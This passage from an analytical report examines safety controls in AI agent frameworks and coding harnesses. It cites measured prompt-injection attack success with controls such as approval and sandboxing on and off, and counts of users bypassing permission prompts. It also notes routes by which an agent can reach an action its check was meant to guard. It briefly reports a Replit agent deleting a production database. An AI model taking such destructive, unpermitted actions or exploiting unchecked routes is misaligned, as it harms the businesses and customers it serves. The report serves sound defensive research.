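| Approval or authorization | 137 | 92.6% |
| Sandboxing or other isolation | 103 | 69.6% |
| Permission rules or policies | 98 | 66.2% |

The 93% figure includes projects with access controls, such as a token that a program must present before it can use an interface, so it isn't the share of projects in which a person approves commands. A shop whose agent had to log in to the payment system would count, even if the agent could then pay any account.

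Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects may control one route to an action and miss another. For example, an agent might be able to change a file with a file tool, a shell command or a plugin, when only the file tool requires approval. In 123 projects, they found that an action checked in one mode might be reachable without that check through another, such as an automatic mode or a setup script. They describe these as situations that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

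Tests of the controls were much rarer than the controls. Ordinary software tests were present in 87% of the projects, and 61% had some tests related to security or safety, but only eight projects (5%) had tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input. Even among the projects where the reviewers had found a path from untrusted text to an action, 97.8% had no such test. This is worrying because a developer can write a simple test of this kind in an afternoon.

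Dai and colleagues counted a control if they found it in the repository, so their figures don't show whether it works or whether anyone uses it. They developed their categories during the review, didn't measure how often reviewers agreed, and give no separate figure for audit logs. Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenHands appear in all three surveys, so similar results are weaker confirmation than they would be from three separate samples.

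### What changes when a control is on

Zhu and colleagues also tested nine of their ten mechanisms, leaving out audit logging because it doesn't block actions. They used six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. In each trial, the agent had a legitimate coding task in an environment that also contained an attack. Automated checks recorded which parts of the task the agent completed and which parts of the attack succeeded. The researchers planned 2,500 trials, ten for each combination of task, harness and setting.

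The table gives the share of checks passed with each mechanism off and on. Each row includes only the harnesses that the researchers could test in both states.

| Mechanism | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
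| Limits on files | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Restrictions on untrusted projects | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Automatic approval had the largest effect on attacks. It also helped agents finish more legitimate tasks, which partly explains its appeal, but the benefit depended heavily on the harness. Task success rose from 50% to 95% in Qwen Code but fell slightly in Claude Code, where attack success rose from 43% to 100%.

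With automatic approval off, a second model reviewed the agent's requests using fixed criteria. The 29.2% therefore applies only to that automated reviewer, and a person might have stopped more or fewer attacks. Even with the same reviewer, the figure ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 82% in Codex CLI, probably because the harnesses differ in which actions they send for review.

People may be much worse than an automated reviewer at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. (Auto mode differs from the automatic approval in the table, which skips the check.) The testers refused about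 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in this result. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Still, the decline over a session supports limiting the shop's manager to a few requests a day.

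The list of allowed commands reduced attack success by 48.1 percentage points and task success by only 1.5. Network isolation reduced attack success by 56.3 points, but it also reduced task success by 24.5. Nearly all of that loss came from parts of the tasks that needed the network.

A list of allowed commands can fail because an allowed program can sometimes do the same thing as a forbidden one. Half of the attack checks still succeeded with the list on, ranging from 18% in Qwen Code to 95% in gptme, another coding harness. Limits on files were even less consistent. They stopped every attack check in Codex CLI but made no difference in Claude Code, where 97.5% succeeded with the limits on or off. Readers therefore can't tell much from a feature list about how well a control works in a particular product.

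Task success rose by 5.2 points with the list of blocked commands on, partly because the attacks would otherwise have spoiled reports that the agents had to produce. The restrictions on untrusted projects lowered task success only because Gemini CLI refused to start. The other four harnesses in that comparison completed all of their task checks.

These rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because each mechanism had its own set of two to four tasks. The low starting rate for read-only mode, for example, left little room for improvement. The researchers used only one main model, and another might resist more or fewer of the attacks. None of the trials used an agent built with any of the eight frameworks.

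### What people switch on and off

Many users may turn off a control even when it is on by default. Anthropic has the most direct figures, because it can observe how people use Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all approval requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Some of them did so only once, so the figure doesn't mean that 62% usually work without approval.

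By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. A rule that covers only a harmless command can be sensible, but many allow any command, or allow a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. They seem to pay more attention when judging a whole plan than when judging one command in a long series.

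In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

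Developers approved actions without close review more often if they knew of security incidents or worrying practices. Perhaps people who use agents heavily are more likely both to hear about incidents and to grow tired of approval requests. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey service, so their percentages don't represent all developers. They also rejected 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because the respondents finished too quickly.

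Some developers store an agent's settings with their code, where researchers can count them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 repositories containing 6,145 configuration files for AI agents. Only 31 of those files, or 0.5%, declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the files that control how software is automatically built and released. The agent figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a simple text search and misses any permission rules that users keep in personal or company settings.

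The types of file used to configure agents probably explain much of the gap between the controls available and the controls in use. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the most common way to configure a coding agent is a context file, which contains written instructions for the model. Depending on the tool, between 61.5% and 100% of repositories had one. A rule in a context file is only a request to the model rather than a declared permission.

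Developers also seem to revise these files rarely. In the larger sample, 74% of the agent configuration files had at most two saved versions, compared with 24% of the build and release files. Agent files are newer, which may account for some of the difference. But developers need to revise permissions whenever they give an agent a new tool. If the shop wrote its rules for `lookup_order` and `send_email` and added `issue_refund` a month later, the old file might contain no limit on refunds.

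## Whether framework defaults decide what developers deploy

If developers seldom change an agent's initial settings, those settings may matter a great deal. If defaults decide what developers deploy, a control such as approval for tools that move money will run in more agents when the framework turns it on by default than when the same framework leaves it off until the integrator turns it on.

Let *r* be the share of integrators who remove a control that is on by default, and *a* the share who add one that is off. The default then changes the share of protected agents by

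(1 − *r*) − *a*.

If no integrator changed the default, *r* and *a* would both be zero, and the default alone would determine which deployments had the control. If every integrator chose without being influenced by the default, the same share would have the control under either default, so the difference would be zero.

Counting opt-in controls doesn't measure this difference. Simply comparing strict and permissive frameworks doesn't measure it either, because careful developers may choose the strict ones and would have protected their agents anyway.

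### Four ways a default could spread

The simplest explanation for why developers keep a default is inertia. The shop's developer connects `issue_refund`, tests it with an $80 refund and sees the money arrive. That test gives the developer no reason to look for an approval setting.

A developer who does find the setting may treat the default as the maintainers' advice. OpenAI's input guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default, so a developer could wrongly conclude that this mode is suitable for an agent that issues refunds.

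Developers also copy tutorials and templates, and the settings in those examples then matter more than the library's. Li and Evans (2016), in *Insecure by Default?*, looked at the login templates, tutorials and documentation of popular web frameworks. Code examples for two of them, Django and Meteor, had error messages such as "User not found", which help an attacker work out which accounts exist. Li and Evans expected developers with little security expertise to keep such choices. But their paper is a short preliminary abstract, and it does not measure how many developers kept them, because the tool they were building to check live websites had not yet produced results.

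Coding assistants may keep old examples in use after a framework changes its defaults, because they are trained on public code, where examples written before the change can outnumber newer ones for years. This is an inference from how the models are trained rather than a measured effect, but it could become more important as developers hand more of their programming to assistants.

The remedy depends on how the default spreads. If developers keep it mainly out of inertia, maintainers can change it in the library, and new projects will pick up the new value. This won't help a developer who copies an example that explicitly sets the old value, so maintainers also have to update their own examples, though they can't update the copies on other people's blogs.

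### Forged requests as a test case

The strongest evidence comes from web frameworks, the libraries developers use to build websites, and much of it concerns cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. The bank accepts the request because the browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie. The browser is a confused deputy, much like the shop's agent. The usual defence is a random token that the bank puts in its own forms and checks when the visitor submits one. The attacker's page doesn't have the token, so the bank rejects its request.

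Web frameworks differ widely in how they provide this defence. *Where We Stand (or Fall)* (Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2021) examined 44 popular frameworks in five programming languages. Eleven had the protection on by default, 17 included it but left it off, and 16 had none built in, though the documentation for 11 of those 16 recommended an outside library. Of the 39 frameworks with a built-in or recommended defence, 16 had documentation that didn't explain what the defence was, so developers could have trouble learning about it.

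### Nine versions of one website

The most controlled comparison, which is also the smallest, comes from a programming contest in which nine professional teams had 30 hours to build the same website. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) reports 91 security flaws later found in the nine sites, with at least four in each. Finifter read all the code to find flaws, and an automated tool attacked the running sites.

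Two of the nine sites were safe from forged requests, and they were the only two whose frameworks offered any protection against them. If the two safe sites had been picked at random, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 36.

This evidence shows only that some support is better than none, not that default protection is better than manual support. One of the safe sites used a framework in which the protection was always on. The other had only what Finifter and Wagner call manual support, a protective function that developers must remember to call each time, and the site's developers did so.

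Their site-by-site results allow a closer comparison between protections that are on by default and those that are off by default but can be enabled once for the whole site. The table shows how many sites were safe in each case.

| Flaw | Protection off by default | Protection on by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged requests | No such site | 1 of 1 safe |
| Insecure login sessions | 3 of 3 safe | 4 of 4 safe |
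| Insecure password storage | 0 of 4 safe | 1 of 1 safe |

The default made no difference for login sessions, because all three teams that had to enable the protection did so. None of the four teams enabled it for passwords. A plausible reason is that developers can't build a login without setting up sessions, while a site with badly stored passwords still works in every ordinary test. An agent without a refund check also works, so passwords are probably the better comparison for agents.

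The password result is based on very few teams, and the paper is inconsistent about two of them. Its table lists opt-in password protection for both, but both used PHP, and according to the text, no PHP framework offered such protection automatically.

The evidence that developers forget protections is stronger. For 30 of the 91 flaws, the developers had correctly used the relevant protective function elsewhere in the same site, so they knew how to use it but missed a place. An integrator can easily make the same mistake with OpenAI's tool guardrails, but has to remember a global hook in CrewAI or a plugin in Google ADK only once.

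Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results suggestive. Three of their 19 statistical tests looked significant, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance. The teams also chose their own frameworks, so a team that cared about security could have picked a safer one.

### Protection that is one setting away

*Impact of Frameworks on Security of JavaScript Applications* (Peguero, 2021), a conference talk, describes three studies of open-source projects with larger samples. The first covered 170 blogs and content management systems that display formatted text from users. Such sites are at risk of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker hides a script in the text and it runs in other visitors' browsers. AngularJS removes such scripts by default, and 12% of the projects that used it were vulnerable. Developers using Jade or EJS had to write a function or find a library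 to remove them, and 38% and 43% of those projects, respectively, were vulnerable.

The second study looked for protection against forged requests in 364 applications. Peguero expected a control built into a framework to work better than a separate plugin. The Sails framework had a built-in control that was off by default, while Express developers had to install a plugin. Only 14% of applications in each group were protected.

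Some of those applications were safe for another reason, because they didn't keep the user's login in a cookie. If we count only those with a forged-request check, the figures are even lower:

| Framework | How developers get the check | Applications that used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sails | Built in, off by default | 7 of 107 (6.5%) |
| Express | Separate plugin | 6 of 109 (5.5%) |
| Koa | Separate plugin | 6 of 100 (6%) |
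| Hapi | Separate plugin | 0 of 48 (0%) |

Including the check in Sails but disabling it by default was therefore hardly better than omitting it. This is discouraging for agent frameworks, whose hooks and approval flows are mostly opt-in.

Peguero attributes the contrast between AngularJS and Sails to their defaults. This explanation fits the numbers, but neither study tests it. AngularJS differs from Jade and EJS both in having a built-in control and in having it on by default, and the second study includes no framework with forged-request protection on by default. The studies also cover different attacks and use projects selected two years apart. The dissertation *Impact of Frameworks on Security of JavaScript Applications* mentions a statistical analysis to rule out other explanations, but statistics can't make up for the lack of a comparison group of Sails applications with the protection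 on from the start.

### When developers switch a protection off

Spring Security, a library for Java applications, turns on protection against forged requests by default. *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications* (Islam, Rahaman and colleagues, 2020) examined 28 GitHub projects that used the library and found that 17 had switched the protection off. These were 6 of the 8 real applications and 11 of the 20 demonstration projects.

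The likely reason is mundane. Spring puts the token in a cookie that scripts on the page can't read. If the developer has built the page with a JavaScript framework, its scripts need the token, and the page fails with an error. One setting makes the cookie readable and keeps the protection. A single line that disables the protection also gets rid of the error, and many developers seem to have stopped there. (Some of the 17 projects may still have been safe, since the attack doesn't work if the login doesn't depend on a cookie.)

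Even with so many removals, the default may have helped. The Spring projects give *r* = 17/28, and the Sails applications give *a* = 7/107. Putting these into the formula gives

(1 − 17/28) − 7/107 ≈ 0.33.

On these figures, turning the protection on by default would protect about another third of all projects. This is a very rough estimate, because it combines a small Java sample, mostly demonstrations, with applications written in another language. But it shows how a default can have a large effect even if most developers reject it.

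Developers also tend to leave bad defaults in place. Spring's recommended password encoder is deliberately slow, to hinder thieves who try to guess passwords. Its default strength of 10 means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rounds of computation. Spring's guide advises a setting that takes about one second per password, but the default took only a tenth of a second on the laptop Islam and colleagues used. They recommended a strength of 14 for that machine, or 16 times as many rounds. Eleven of the 28 projects used a setting the researchers considered too weak. The researchers believe that developers leave the strength alone because they assume the default is secure enough.

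They suggest a similar explanation for a missing header that limits which scripts a page may run. Spring sends several other security headers automatically, so developers may assume that it sends this one too. Agent frameworks could create the same false confidence. OpenAI's SDK checks argument types, records traces and limits the number of turns without any setup, so an integrator may think that it also checks who receives a payment.

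### Open and closed defaults in agents

Most evidence on agents comes from harnesses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares what 21 agent systems, including some frameworks, allow by default. Aider, a coding agent, has an open default with no sandbox. Codex has a closed default that keeps the agent in its workspace without network access. Claude Code falls in between, allowing some actions and asking the user about others.

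Wang and colleagues argue that strict defaults become more permissive with use. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent gains a permission, and users rarely take permissions back. Only two of the systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, offered any way to narrow an agent's permissions. A product with a strict default could therefore end up nearly as permissive as one with an open default.

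This is a reasonable inference from how the products work, but Wang and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't measure drift. Anthropic's usage figures support part of the argument, since many Claude Code users have written rules that allow shell commands in advance. However, the figures don't show how individual users' permissions change over time.

Wang and colleagues also blame open defaults for every public incident in their sample. Their example is an agent on the programming platform Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025. But elsewhere in the paper, they trace the incident to a sandbox configuration that granted too much access. The two accounts may be compatible, but the case is weak evidence about what happens when people leave a default unchanged.

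Drift would probably look different in an agent built with a framework. The shop's manager can't permanently loosen the agent's controls with a click unless the shop's developer builds a button for it. In OpenAI's SDK, an "always approve" decision lasts only for that run. Drift is more likely to come from a developer who raises the $100 approval threshold after customers complain about slow refunds. That change would at least appear in the code's history, where a colleague could question it.

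People are more likely to keep a strict default if it interrupts them less. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code run commands inside a sandbox without asking reduced its approval requests by 84%. Users then have much less reason to turn approval off, although the sandbox has to be configured correctly.

OpenClaw's safety controls are optional, and few public configurations use them. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 82 readable configuration files had sandboxing on and only three had limits on running commands. It also found that 55% of 393 community templates had no security instructions. This pattern would appear whether users left the defaults unchanged or copied other people's settings, but without a version of OpenClaw that has sandboxing on by default, nobody can say how many users would have kept it on.

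A search found no study of how often public projects built on the eight frameworks use their approval or hook features. The review of 157 projects by Dai and colleagues comes closest, but its project list gives each project's purpose, interface and popularity, not the framework it was built on. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) collected 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 developer discussions to find out what difficulties developers have with ten widely used frameworks. Those projects would be a good starting point for counting how often the features are used.

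### What carries over to a refund

The same check for forged requests works for a bank or a blog, because the framework only has to create a random token and later compare two copies of it. A refund limit depends on the business, so no framework can supply one that is ready to use.

In 2011, Finifter and Wagner knew of no framework that automatically protected against authorization flaws. They considered these flaws fundamentally different from other vulnerabilities because protecting against them requires a correct policy. The web evidence therefore applies best to controls that a framework can supply in full. The table lists some defaults that agent frameworks could adopt without knowing anything about the shop.

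| Control | Possible default | Why an integrator might turn it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input guardrail | Finish the check before the agent starts | Every reply takes longer |
| Failed check | Block the tool call | An outage stops legitimate refunds |
| Audit log | Store every call and its result locally | It takes up space and contains personal data |
| Approval | Hold every call to a tool not marked as read-only | Staff receive too many requests |
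| Per-call authorization | Refuse to start if a payment tool has no rule | Writing a rule takes time |

The first three most resemble a forged-request check. They have some drawbacks, but most integrators could keep them on without changing how their business works, so turning them on by default would probably protect many more agents.

Developers are more likely to turn approval off, as with Spring's protection. A Spring developer has to deal with the error only once, while building the page, but approval requests keep coming for as long as the agent is in service. A default that doesn't distinguish an $80 refund from a $4,000 one would send both to the manager. The shop would soon have to add a threshold or turn approval off, and turning it off is easier.

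With per-call authorization, the default can only require the integrator to decide. Some would write a proper rule, and others would write `allow_all`. The web studies provide little evidence of how many would do each, because developers don't have to write anything to leave forged-request protection on.

Developers may be more likely to keep an authorization check if it is part of a feature they want. In the contest, the site with always-on protection used Spring Web Flow, a framework that uses tokens to track a visitor's path through a series of pages. The same tokens stop forged requests, so the developers couldn't remove the protection without giving up the feature. A refund tool tied to one order could work similarly, because the model wouldn't have to supply an account number, which would also make the agent more reliable. A framework that made such tools easy to build would give integrators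 a reason to use them even if they never thought about security.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of a safety control's default setting by comparing projects started before and after a framework changed it. The control has to exist in both versions, or the study would measure the effect of adding the control.

Electron, a framework for desktop applications, has already made two of its defaults safer. Version 5.0.0 stopped giving web content direct access to Node.js, which can read files and run programs, unless the developer allows it. Version 12.0.0 began separating the page's scripts from more privileged code by default. In the talk's third study, Peguero examined 141 Electron applications and found 15 problems with the first setting and 13 with the second, but the talk doesn't compare applications from before and after the changes.

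LangChain's planned change of default from batched to per-call approval would be a clean test of whether defaults affect what developers deploy, because both modes already exist. But it would show only which mode developers use once they have chosen to add approval. Testing whether a default affects that choice would require a framework to turn on approval, or another complete control, for everyone.

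The researchers would collect projects started in the six months before and after the release, along with projects from a similar framework that changed nothing. The second framework is needed because developers may become more careful for other reasons, such as news of a large theft. If *C* is the share of projects with the control in the changed framework and *K* the share in the comparison framework, the estimated effect is

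(*C*after − *C*before) − (*K*after − *K*before).

For example, if the share rose from 10% to 55% in the changed framework and from 12% to 17% in the other, the default would account for 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points.

An effect that large would be easy to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference when about 15% of projects have the control, the researchers would need roughly 400 projects in each of the four groups, or about 1,600 in total. The 2025 study of developer practices collected about that many from ten frameworks, but here they would all have to come from two.

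Researchers should group projects by start date rather than installed framework version, because developers who update promptly may also be more careful about security. Searching the code for the control wouldn't be enough, since that would count code that approves every request automatically. A better test would be to run each project with a fake payment tool, request a refund that should be held for approval, and see whether the tool receives it. Repeating the test six months later would show how many developers had removed the control.

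The same study could help separate inertia from copying. If the maintainers changed the library in March and the tutorials in June, a jump in March would suggest inertia, and a jump in June would suggest copying. To test coding assistants, the researchers could ask several of them to build the shop's agent and count how often the code explicitly sets the old value. The researchers would need to interview developers to find out whether they had read the default as advice.

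Public projects are an imperfect guide to what businesses do. In the Spring sample, developers switched off the protection in 75% of real applications and 55% of demonstrations, so the researchers should report the two groups separately. A maintainer could get better evidence with a randomized trial. Using the command that creates a new project, the maintainer could turn approval on for half of the developers who agreed to take part, tell all of them how to change the setting, and later ask permission to check whether it was still on. Developers with private code could take part too, because the maintainer would need to know only that one setting.

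## Whether maintainers' incentives leave the controls underbuilt

A framework's maintainers could make their next release hold every payment for approval, or block a call whenever the check on it crashes. They rarely do. One explanation is that they have little to gain, because someone else loses the money when an agent sends it to a stranger. If that is right, better advice to maintainers won't change much unless someone also gives them a reason to build the controls.

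### When a missing control is underbuilt

A control can be missing for a good reason. No framework includes a rule about the shop's refunds, for example, because only the integrator can write that policy. A control is underbuilt if integrators and the people their agents affect would together pay more for it than it costs, but maintainers don't build it.

Let *V* be the control's value to all integrators, minus the trouble it causes them, and *T* the harm it prevents to third parties, such as customers whose addresses would otherwise leak. If the control costs *c* to build and support and brings the maintainers a gain of *g*, it is underbuilt when

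*g* < *c* < *V* + *T*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fail-closed default costs $300,000 to build. It is worth $100 to each of 5,000 integrators, or $500,000 in total, and it prevents $200,000 of harm to their customers. The maintainers gain $50,000 in extra sales. The control is worth building because integrators and their customers benefit by $700,000, but the maintainers would lose $250,000 on it. The integrators could pool their money to pay for it, but under an open licence everyone gets the control once it exists, so each integrator does best to wait for the others to pay.

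Nobody has measured these quantities for a real framework. Arcjet and VotalAI sell security checks for agents and presumably expect integrators to buy them, which is some indirect evidence about *V*. With these products, a finished agent can also have controls that its framework lacks.

The argument that incentives cause the gap has four premises:

1. The harm from a missing control falls on integrators and third parties, not on maintainers.
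2. Developers choose frameworks for quick starts and new features.
3. Contributors would rather do other work than security.
4. The companies behind open frameworks earn money from hosted products that include access control and audit features.

The first two premises imply a low *g*. The third raises *c*, because maintainers have to pay or persuade people to do work they dislike. The fourth gives a company a reason to keep a control out of the free version even when it would be cheap to include.

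### Who pays for the $4,000 refund

The shop loses $4,000 if the agent pays account 20886103, and the customer loses their privacy if the agent emails an order history to a stranger. The MIT and Apache licences disclaim warranties and limit liability, so the shop probably has no claim against the maintainers in either case.

The shop can't easily blame the software when a customer complains, either. Metere's paper on a security-hardened AI assistant, *enclawed* (2026), cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The case concerned a chatbot's text, not a tool call, but a shop whose agent leaked a customer's address would probably be in a similar position.

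Maintainers would bear some of the harm from a widely reported theft, because it would damage the framework's reputation and well-informed integrators would move to a safer competitor. This pressure works only if integrators can tell before a theft which framework is safer. That is difficult when "guardrail" can refer to code that never receives a tool call, and when, as Wei found, the most capable projects don't consistently have the strongest controls. Customers have even less influence, because they don't choose the framework and usually don't know which one is used.

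The first premise therefore holds for direct losses. It is weaker for large companies such as Google and Microsoft, because a bad reputation could hurt their other products.

### What wins users

Popularity figures give some support to the idea that a striking demonstration attracts developers faster than careful engineering does. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, studied 15 open-source agent projects, including six of the eight frameworks compared here. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, grew fastest, gaining 111,967 GitHub stars in April 2023. People had shared demonstrations in which it seemed to do research, write code and plan travel by itself.

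Interest in AutoGPT faded within months. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been its tendency to get stuck in loops that used up users' paid model credits. If so, AutoGPT lost users partly because it lacked a control, namely good failure handling. But that gap cost users money right away, while a missing refund check costs nothing until an attack.

Stars are also a weak measure of real use. AutoGPT has about 9 code contributors for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain. Zhang and colleagues flagged 27.7% of the stars for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, as anomalous, mostly because they came from new accounts with empty profiles. Maintainers who want more stars have a reason to polish the five-minute tutorial, but those stars may not come from paying businesses.

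Commit records show what maintainers work on. Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, used a language model to classify 42,266 code changes from their descriptions. The changes came from eight projects, three of which are in this comparison:

| Project | Improvements | Bug fixes | Adaptations to new requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
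| CrewAI | 44.2% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
| LangChain | 39.2% | 26.9% | 25.3% |
| LlamaIndex | 34.2% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| All eight projects | 40.8% | 27.4% | 24.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that these projects put new features ahead of repairs. However, their scheme has no category for security, so a new approval flow could count as an improvement, just as a new chat connector could. A lower share of improvements also doesn't correspond to better controls. LlamaIndex has the lowest share of the three, but its 2025 releases were the only ones in this comparison without a hook that could block a call.

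The second premise is therefore plausible for attention, at least in a framework's first months. It is unknown whether the premise also holds for businesses choosing a framework for payments.

### What contributors would rather do

The Linux Foundation (2020) and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science surveyed nearly 1,200 people who contribute to open-source software. Respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security, or about 54 minutes in every 40 hours, and had little wish to spend more. Their main reasons for contributing were to add a feature or fix they needed, to learn, and to do creative or enjoyable work.

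In the survey report, the 2.27% is the share of time spent "responding to security issues". *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (Cloutier, 2021) reproduces this wording. People often quote the figure as the share for all security work, but designing a safer default wouldn't clearly fall under the report's description.

A newer survey by Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers on behalf of its customers, gives a higher figure. It covered more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams reports in *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security* that they spent 11% of their time on security, up from 4% in Tidelift's 2021 survey, and 35% on new features, up from 25%. Tidelift changed the answer categories between the two surveys, which may account for part of both increases. Its definition of security work is also broad, covering code scanning, insecure dependencies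 and compliance as well as fixes, so the 11% isn't comparable with the Linux Foundation's 2.27%.

In Tidelift's survey, professional and semi-professional maintainers spent only slightly more of their time on security than unpaid hobbyists did (13% compared with 10%). The difference in practices was larger. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports Tidelift's finding that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to adopt critical security and maintenance practices. Tidelift has an interest in this result because its business depends on the idea that payment improves security.

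These surveys cover open-source software in general, but companies run all eight agent frameworks. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 37.7% of LangChain's code contributors list a company on their GitHub profile, as do 38.9% of CrewAI's and 52.5% of Microsoft Agent Framework's. These figures probably understate the role of paid staff, because someone who fixed one typo counts as much as a full-time employee, and many employees leave the company field blank. A company can also assign engineers to security work even if they don't enjoy it.

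Another weakness of the surveys as evidence for the third premise is that they measure time spent on vulnerabilities, dependencies and similar chores, whereas an approval flow is a new feature, which is the work contributors like. Their dislike of security work is more likely to affect the parts of a control that nobody sees, such as testing what happens when a check crashes. Lack of training may add to the problem. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024) reports that maintainers typically have no security background and that many projects don't use even the easily configured security features of their code-hosting platform.

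### What the companies sell

LangChain and CrewAI give away their libraries and charge for hosted services. The table shows which safety-related features each service includes in its free plan and which require its most expensive plan. The entries come from LangChain's *Pricing* and CrewAI's *Plans for every stage*.

| Service | Free plan | Only in the Enterprise plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangSmith (November 2026) | Tracing, with 5,000 traces a month | Custom single sign-on, custom access rules based on roles or attributes, audit logs |
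| CrewAI's platform (October 2026) | Tracing, guardrails and human input, with 50 workflow runs a month | Single sign-on, role-based access, identities for agents' workloads, redaction of personal data, policies |

The features that LangChain reserves for Enterprise customers wouldn't stop or explain the $4,000 refund, so they support the fourth premise less strongly than they seem to. The access rules govern what the shop's employees can do in LangSmith. LangChain's *Audit logs* describes a record of who took "administrative and configuration actions", such as changing a role, inviting a member or deleting a key. LangSmith keeps that record for up to 400 days. The refund would be in a trace, and LangSmith keeps an ordinary trace for 14 days, or 180 days for an extra fee. An accountant who asked about the refund three weeks later could find out who had edited the project's settings, but not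 necessarily what the agent had sent to the payment provider.

LangChain's free library includes both the middleware that can block the refund and the middleware that holds it for a manager, so there is little sign that LangChain withholds these controls to sell them.

CrewAI is a better example. In its AWS Marketplace listing, it advertises "policy driven approvals, and immutable audit logs for every agent execution" as part of its paid platform. Integrators using the open library have to write the approval step inside a hook and build their own audit log from events. CrewAI therefore appears to charge for controls that its free library leaves to the integrator, though a sales listing doesn't show how well the paid versions work.

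Even this doesn't prove that CrewAI weakened the library to protect its sales. Storing logs costs money every month, and a log is more trustworthy if somebody other than the shop holds a copy, so it makes sense to keep one in a hosted service. The approvals are harder to explain this way, because an approval step can run in the shop's own program, as it does in the other frameworks.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services earn far more from models and cloud computing than they could from selling an approval feature, so they benefit mainly from getting more agents into use. This gives them a reason to add controls that reassure cautious customers, such as banks, and to avoid controls that make it harder for beginners to get started.

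### Maintainers who hand the problem to developers

The licences settle who pays, but they don't settle who should fix a weakness. Likaj and colleagues, whose survey of 44 web frameworks counted defences against forged requests, also sent the frameworks' developers 157 reports of security risks. The responses show how often maintainers accepted the work:

| Response | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed and already patched | 27 |
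| Confirmed, patch in progress | 28 |
| Under review | 24 |
| No reply | 17 |
| Code no longer maintained or replaced | 18 |
| No action, because the team didn't confirm the risk or considered its impact low | 43 |

For 12 of the 14 types of risk in the reports, at least one team replied that the developers who use the framework should deal with it. For 10, at least one team accepted the problem and patched its code. For 6, one team fixed the risk while another did not. The researchers didn't ask application developers for their view, so they measured disagreement between framework teams.

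Some of those teams responded differently to the same weakness. Several frameworks sign their security tokens with a secret key from the developer, and an attacker can forge tokens if the key is easy to guess. CakePHP and Vert.x-Web patched this. The Flask and Express teams questioned whether checking the developer's key was their job. Similarly, Masonite and Hapi both left a check for forged requests off by default. Masonite's team turned it on, while Hapi's team expected developers to turn it on themselves. Peguero's survey suggests developers don't, since none of its 48 Hapi applications had the check.

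These examples fit the claim that maintainers can pass a risk on without suffering much for it. But all the teams gave away a web framework and had broadly similar incentives, so incentives can't explain why Masonite and Hapi decided differently. The maintainers' views about what a framework is for must have mattered too.

Metere makes a stronger version of this point about OpenClaw, the AI assistant. OpenClaw connects to more than 24 chat platforms and more than 40 model providers, and turns each one on as soon as the user enters login details. Metere argues that a product valued for connecting to everything can't also block outside connections by default. Strict defaults would take away what thousands of existing users were promised, however much the maintainers care about security. On this view, even a generous donation wouldn't remove the obstacle, because it lies in what the product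 is for.

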